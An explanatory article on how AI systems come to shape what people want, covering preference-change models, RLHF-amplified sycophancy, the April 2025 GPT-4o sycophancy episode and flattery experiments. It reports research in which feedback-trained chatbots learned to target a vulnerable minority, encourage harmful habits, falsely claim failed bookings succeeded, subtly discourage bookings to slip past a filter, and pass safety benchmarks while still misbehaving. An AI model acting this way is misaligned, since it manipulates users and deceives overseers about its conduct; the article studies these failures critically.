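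One of their examples is Alice, who is worried about her health and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both requests, and the choice gets harder if the assistant caused the change. If its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries, since she is happier eating burgers without guilt than hearing reminders about vegetables. Alice would end up satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this change when she made the first request.

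### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Their main thought experiment is simpler. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step, even if he was a believer before. The ordinary Bob never wants to see this material, including at times when he has become a believer. The believer always wants to see it, including at times when he has stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues give the two Bobs these scores for each step:

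| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points, because Bob is not yet a believer and objects to it. Each later one gains 100 points, because by then he is a believer.

| Steps counted | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
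|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the system scores highest by converting Bob immediately and keeping him converted. Recommender systems trained on long-run clicks are scored in roughly this way, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

The usual mathematical description of a system that acts step by step is a Markov decision process. It has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how likely each next state is after each action, and a reward function $R$ that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

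$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

The set $\Theta$ contains the inner states the person could be in. An inner state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ now gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next inner state, so the system's action $a_t$ can change the person as well as the world. Each inner state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can score differently depending on the person's inner state.

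A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the lights of every inner state the person could reach. In symbols, no policy $\pi$ maximises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_\theta(1)+R_\theta(2)+\dots+R_\theta(H)\right]$$

under every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ at once. Here $R_\theta(k)$ is the score that inner state $\theta$ gives to the $k$-th step, and $H$ is the horizon. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy for the ordinary Bob is never to show him conspiracy theories, and the best policy for the believer is always to show them.

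An engineer might try to avoid the problem by treating Bob's inner state as part of the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that such a function either scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, which is an unacknowledged choice, or leaves open which preferences to use.

### Long horizons and short ones

The calculations for Bob illustrate a more general theorem about cases with two possible inner states, no randomness and irreversible influence. Suppose that, over an endless run, the person's average score per step can be higher after the influence than the best average without it. Then a system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will score highest by influencing the person, provided its horizon is long enough.

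The proof works because the loss from influencing someone is limited, while the gain keeps growing. If changing a person loses 1,000 points and then yields one extra point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he reverts if the system stops, but the same reasoning applies. Even if the ordinary Bob loathed the material ten times as much, at −1,000, converting him would still produce a net gain from the thirteenth step.

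Perhaps Bob should have objected more strongly. If he knew the horizon, he could report a score so low that converting him would never be worthwhile. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his score, the ordinary Bob could lower his again, and they would continue this way indefinitely.

A horizon of one step protects the ordinary Bob, since −100 is worse than 10, but it doesn't protect people in general. Carroll and colleagues show this with clickbait. A misleading headline scores well immediately, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, and later scores fall. A one-step system shows clickbait because it doesn't count the later loss. A system that counts several steps shows ordinary news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later scores to reduce. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon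 can also let a system discover influence that takes many steps to establish, such as habits of addictive use.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos by how much watching time it predicted they would add over the viewer's whole session. It chose one recommendation at a time, but its predictions depended on what the viewer and the system would do next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of the system's own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will approach the best long-horizon policy. Real predictions are noisy and viewers' circumstances change, so no one knows how close deployed systems get.

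### Is Bob better off?

Some people would defend the scoring that converts Bob. They might say that if the believer really gains 100 points a step, Bob is better off as a believer, and our discomfort is a prejudice in favour of his old self. This defence assumes that scores from different times can be added up and that a point means the same to the believer as to the ordinary Bob, but philosophers dispute both assumptions.

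In another example from Carroll and colleagues, this scoring overrides a preference that the person never loses. At first she scores it 5 when the system leaves her alone and 0 when it interferes. After an interference, the scores rise to 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone yields 15 points, while interfering twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system interferes.

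Whether this is a mistake depends on what the higher numbers mean. If interference makes her happier, the system may be doing her a favour, like a friend who drags her to a party. If it only makes her score more generously, she has gained nothing. Carroll and colleagues would respect the judgement she makes in both states. That seems right as long as researchers can't tell which has happened.

### Eight ways of keeping score

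Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, one of which is scoring by the preferences of the moment. Another of their test cases comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

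The table gives the best policy under each objective when Bob starts as his ordinary self. The system looks several steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective, and the preferences that score each step | Bob | The poet | The news reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: those he has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final: those he has at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | News |
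| Initial: those he had at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift: those he would have had by then without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained: those he has at that step, but they must develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic: those he has now, counting one step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until he is disillusioned |
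| Privileged: one set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable: every set he could come to have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The case for the final objective is that people often judge best in hindsight. But it gives a system even more reason to convert Bob than the real-time objective does. With only one step, converting him earns 100 points, because Bob does the scoring after he has become a believer, and leaving him alone earns 10. Later preferences also aren't always more considered. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose answers to moral questions changed over several sessions, some of whom came to use fewer of the facts in front of them. Designers might reasonably ignore that change if they want an AI system to follow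 the preferences people have when they weigh all the information. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

A system that serves the initial self instead can still have a reason to change a person's preferences, even though the later ones don't count, as Derek's case shows. The surest way to satisfy his ambition is to make him a poet, and becoming a poet makes him dislike poetry. He then scores his life at −10 for every step, and the system keeps encouraging him because the young Derek would have wanted it to. Carroll and colleagues point out that his later misery could be any amount worse without affecting the initial score.

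The initial objective can also trap people in the preferences they start with, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers first learn what a user called Charlie approves of and then train it to earn that approval over many conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Similarly, if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers and asks it to stop, it will convert him again. Asking him again every few months what he wants may not help, because a believer will say he wants to stay a believer.

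The natural-shift objective avoids some of this by allowing for the ways people change anyway. It resembles the baseline of natural preference shifts in the earlier recommender simulations by some of the same researchers. But without the system, Derek would have stayed idle and kept his ambition, so a system with this objective still makes him a poet. The news reader would have kept trusting his recommendations, so his disillusionment never affects the score and the clickbait continues. The objective also doesn't reward the system for helping people become wiser than they would have become on their own.

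The constrained objective rules out all influence. In most of the test cases, the only policy it allows is to do nothing, and a tutor or therapist that must leave its users exactly as they would have been without it is of little use.

With a privileged objective, the designers decide which preferences are the right ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues have no complaint about such an objective if the designers choose well. But nobody can put a person into that ideal condition and ask her what she wants. Even if the preferences are well chosen, the system can change the person into someone who no longer has them, as happened to Derek.

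Carroll and colleagues devised the unambiguously desirable objective themselves. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right]\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in }\Theta$$

Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. This allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and everyone Taylor could become agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor towards either career. But such agreement is rare, and any one version of the person can veto help. The ordinary Bob rightly vetoes every policy that includes even one conspiracy theory, but an addict could also veto treatment today that they would be grateful for later.

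### Does every objective fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that a system may be unable to help. Their examples establish this, since one clear failure is enough to show that an objective can go wrong. The examples don't show how often any of the objectives would go wrong with real people. The list also isn't exhaustive, and the paper contains no proof that other objectives must fail too.

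The example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, gives a better reason for pessimism. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are identical, and the system's actions change them in the same way. Any rule that looks only at the scores and how actions change them must therefore treat the two cases alike, so it can't both get Diana to exercise and protect Bob from being turned into a conspiracy theorist.

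Many people would want to treat Bob and Diana differently, although some would say that Diana's trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana acquires some energy, but the numbers don't include this difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that designers could ever supply all the relevant facts. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about how one's own preferences change. Ammann's test of whether a person can still correct the course of a change concerns this kind of preference. The argument is therefore strong against any rule that only adds up or compares how satisfied each version of a person is, but weaker against rules that also depend on how the change came about.

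Three of the eight objectives also depend on a baseline of doing nothing, which is as hard to define for a news feed as it was for Ruth's app. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might make acceptable compromises. People already help their friends, pupils and patients without a theory of what they owe to each version of a changing person, and mostly do so acceptably. Societies also hold elections, although mathematicians have proved that no voting system meets every reasonable requirement.

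This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem makes helpful AI impossible, but it is less reassuring about systems that maximise a score. Training searches through thousands of policies for the one that earns the highest rating, which a teacher doesn't usually do when changing a pupil's tastes. The search can find policies that no decent teacher would consider.

### Keeping up with a person who changes

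One response to lock-in is to make systems update their picture of the user faster. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a simulated society of 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. As social conditions change, some values suit the new conditions better than others. People gradually learn the better-suited values from experience and pick up other values from their neighbours. Each assistant pulls its user towards its estimate of the user's values, which is always somewhat out of date.

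For one person without neighbours, the model is

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. $V$ is the person's values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ is the values that suit current conditions. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $w$ is how fast the person learns from experience, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If conditions change at a steady rate, the person's values end up

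$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps behind. With the default settings of $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$, that is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20. If the assistant updated four times as fast, the lag would fall to 25.

The person may not notice any of this. In the model, people use their assistant less when its estimate of them seems wrong, but the long-run gap between $V$ and $M$ does not depend on how hard the assistant pulls. After a large sudden change in conditions, simulated people recovered quickly if their assistants pulled weakly, but remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily if the assistants pulled strongly.

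These results depend on the assumption that conditions determine which values are best and that people tend to learn them. If a society were sliding into fanaticism, an assistant that kept its user decent would count as a failure in this model. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical prescriptions and accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Faster updating wouldn't help Bob either, because an assistant that kept perfectly up to date would adopt the believer's preferences as soon as he had them.

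Tomašev and colleagues also mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. The result then depends on the weights. If the ordinary Bob and the believer count equally, showing a conspiracy theory scores an average of 0 and doing nothing scores −45, so the system should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if the ordinary Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. It is also unclear why the believer should have any weight, since he will exist only if the system creates him.

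### Limiting how far a system may move someone

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the position that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. It argues that the unambiguously desirable objective is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. It proposes instead that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints on how the person changes.

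The constraint on the amount of influence compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\leq B,\qquad \Delta_t\leq\delta_{\max}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at step $t$, and $d$ is some measure of distance. $\Delta_t$ is how far the system has moved the person's expected preferences from where they would have been under the baseline. $B$ is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap on each step.

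Suppose Ruth's liking for short videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.2 under the baseline, and the app raises it to 0.5 and keeps it there. The distance is 0.3 at every step, so with a budget of 5, the app is within its limit for sixteen steps and over it on the seventeenth, although Ruth hasn't changed since the first. A music teacher who gave her a lasting love of jazz would exceed the budget in the same way. The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits distance from the baseline, so a system could move Ruth all the way to the cap in one step. The formula also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could register no influence. These look like faults a better formula could correct.

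The other constraints concern the kind of change. One is that the person should endorse what happened when looking back from the end. Bob would endorse it once he had become a believer, so this test fails to protect him for the same reason the final objective does. Another is that the system must not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This would protect Bob while still letting Diana's trainer nudge her, a distinction the scores alone could not make. It wouldn't help Ruth, because her taste for short videos doesn't rest on a mistaken belief.

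The paper also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and a sense of identity, to general values. A system should not set these layers against each other, for example by encouraging a craving that undermines something the person is committed to. This might apply to Ruth if she still thinks of herself as a pianist. Finally, the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep her options open.

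*Constructive Alignment* outlines an approach but reports no experiment, and it leaves others to choose the distance measure, the limits and the baseline. The baseline might be no intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. The paper acknowledges that no intervention is the wrong standard for someone with an addiction, whose preferences are already developing badly. Designers would still have to judge which changes are good for people, but they would have to state that judgement in advance as a baseline and limits, which a regulator or a user could inspect and dispute.

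## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers leave much of this judgement to ratings, an approach that resembles the final objective. People compare pairs of answers or press a thumbs-up button, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones they favoured.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether his essay is ready to hand in. If he can't tell for himself, he may give a thumbs-up to "It's excellent" whether or not that is true. The chatbot can therefore get his approval by pleasing him instead of helping him improve the essay. Chatbots can get unearned approval by lying about a failed task, or through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

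### How training amplifies a bias

In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a separate program to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This program, the reward model, then scores the chatbot's answers during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the chatbot ends up giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

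$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is an answer's probability before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score for it, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 across all the answers.

Suppose a user says he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before training, the chatbot agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him the other 80%. The table shows how often it agrees after training if the reward model scores one kind of answer a single point above the other.

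| | Weak training ($\beta=1$) | Strong training ($\beta=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores one point higher | 40% | 83% |
| Correction scores one point higher | 8% | 1% |

The training amplifies the reward model's bias in either direction, but only if the chatbot sometimes agreed with the mistake beforehand.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that go along with the user or to answers that correct the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 answers of each kind per question. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated many answers to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, the chatbot agreed with users' errors more often. On the other prompts, the same procedure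 made it more accurate. Ratings seem to reward accuracy in most such cases, but flattery in a large minority.

The bias could arise because raters like supportive answers, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. Users' ratings are also worrying because a chatbot often has information about the user who will rate it. It usually has none about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that paid raters have in common.

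### Picking out the vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

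| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to someone tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Support for the habit | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Making a booking with a tool that returns an error | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advising someone who is unsure about trying something harmful | The user's good experience after trying it | Play down the dangers, so that more users tried it |
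| Answering political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, also learned it.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as a change in preferences. In the first task, the user already wants to gamble, and the model only exploits that desire. The advice task comes closer to an influence incentive, because the model gets higher ratings later in the conversation if it first changes what the user decides to do.

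Most people who want help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. The researchers therefore repeated the first task with two kinds of user. The "gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. One was an IT manager who was struggling to quit smoking and tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. The other users' profiles suggested that they were independent, and they did not reward such encouragement.

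Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when their profiles did not describe them as gullible. No one had told the model to look for vulnerable people, but any policy that treated both groups alike would have lost reward from one group, so the training favoured one that distinguished between them.

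One of the two main fixes the researchers tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without this fix, the tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared.

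The other fix was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to detect, and probably for customers too.

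Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it sometimes proposed deceiving him for his own benefit. This may not be evidence of intent, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect how it produces its answer.

The experiment was an early demonstration with small models, and the researchers designed the simulated users so that flattery or deception would work on them. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not how large that minority is among real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead real evaluators about whether its answers are correct. Less than six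 months later, OpenAI had a problem with users' ratings in a product that 500 million people used each week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

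The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. Its reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that the model was manipulating people by calling them brilliant, visionary and even divine.

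OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would probably do well in it.

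By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early.

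OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But as with YouTube's longer horizons, it could also reward a model for changing people to be easier to satisfy.

The episode is the best public evidence that users' ratings can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes.

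### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People noticed the April update because its flattery was so extreme. Milder flattery may be harder to notice and can still affect people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Their later version in *Science* (2026) adds another experiment.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, on three sets of material. The first was ordinary requests for advice, with replies from newspaper columnists or Reddit users for comparison. The human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart shows the difference from the human baseline. That would put the models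 at about 87%. The calculation excludes replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the person's conduct, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

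Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table compares those who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

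| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the quarrel meant apologising, trying to make things better or changing one's own behaviour. The participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined quarrels. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

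Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and in the live chat said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery, and they described the flattering and critical models as objective, fair or honest about equally often. Labelling a reply as coming from an AI lowered people's trust in it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

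These comparisons have no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The results show that a single conversation with a chatbot can change how people judge their own conduct. But nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' quarrels, so the results don't show that the flattered group was more mistaken. The researchers surveyed participants straight after the conversations, so the surveys don't show whether the effect lasted or prolonged anyone's quarrel.

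A later experiment partly supplies the missing comparison. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots, according to a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026). One chatbot validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

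### Measurements of 2026 models

Counting all agreement as sycophancy exaggerates the problem, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to provoke such agreement, each for a particular fictional user, and sent them to 14 models. The newest were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

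The rates varied greatly between models, from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Putting a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without any profile, the average rate was 34.2% when the message signalled that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. This shows that widely used models already adjust their agreement to signs of what a user wants to hear, although it isn't the deliberate-looking targeting that Williams and colleagues produced.

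Some newer models are less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, although "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising, have increased slightly. Progress on related kinds of honesty is less steady. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than the company's other recent models when told to assert falsehoods that seem harmless.

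Some sycophancy appears before approval training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Including a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt influenced even base models, which have only learned to predict text. A claim from a professor influenced them more than one from someone who is usually wrong.

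However, base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave way more often than its base model, including versions trained only on example answers and not yet on people's preferences. Models may therefore start giving way to objections before anyone rewards them for approval, even if such rewards later make the problem worse.

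### Is flattery just a defect?

One could argue that this is a correctable defect that has little to do with manipulation. OpenAI withdrew its faulty update within days, and some models in the Meta study had rates close to zero. According to Lee, in a Georgia Tech simulation, one instruction not to simply agree reduced replies endorsing delusions by 73.8%.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a structural problem that no amount of preference data will solve. People choose between two answers without giving a reason, so the data doesn't show whether they chose an answer because it was better or merely because it was more agreeable.

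Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined data that count against such a strong conclusion. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias evidently depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge, and a company can change both.

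Other fixes also have problems. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a chatbot agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect the agreement. The chatbot might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, much as happened in the booking task when the filter missed subtle discouragement. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria rewarded replies that validate the user's views. A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately about six percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria.

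The evidence so far suggests that companies can greatly reduce the average rate of sycophancy, but this doesn't settle whether sycophancy is manipulation. If a shop stops its staff from misleading customers by changing how it pays commission, the staff were still manipulating customers before the change.

Training most clearly encourages flattery when the reward model scores agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it. Flattery that grows for this reason meets Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation without intent, since it exists partly because it tends to win people over. A base model's deference to a professor doesn't meet the condition, because it presumably comes from patterns in the model's training text. Two chatbots could therefore give the same flattering answer, with only one of them manipulating the user.

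Flattery also varies in how covert it is. Many users recognized GPT-4o's praise as flattery within days, so it was a poor example of hidden influence. The replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were a much better example, because people took them for objective advice. Milder flattery may therefore be more manipulative, and it is also less likely to produce the complaints that would lead a company to correct it.

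The harm a chatbot does by seeking approval may be slight, as when it overpraises a poem, but could be severe if it encourages an eating disorder. The best evidence is for an effect between these extremes, in which people became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. This would matter more if it happened in many conversations over several years. Average rates can also hide harm to a few people. A model like the one Williams and colleagues trained would treat 98% of its users well, so a company that tracked only its overall sycophancy score could conclude that it had fixed the defect.

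## AI systems against expert human persuaders

A chatbot trained on ratings may change people's judgement as a side effect of pleasing them. Other researchers have told chatbots to change people's minds and compared them with skilled human persuaders. Persuasion here means changing someone's mind or behaviour through any communication, including lies as well as sound arguments.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe four experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They recorded their plans before collecting any data, a practice called preregistration, so they could not simply pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

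### Debaters, canvassers and a faster opponent

In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated the proposal again. Their randomly assigned partner was an AI model instructed to persuade them about the proposal, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

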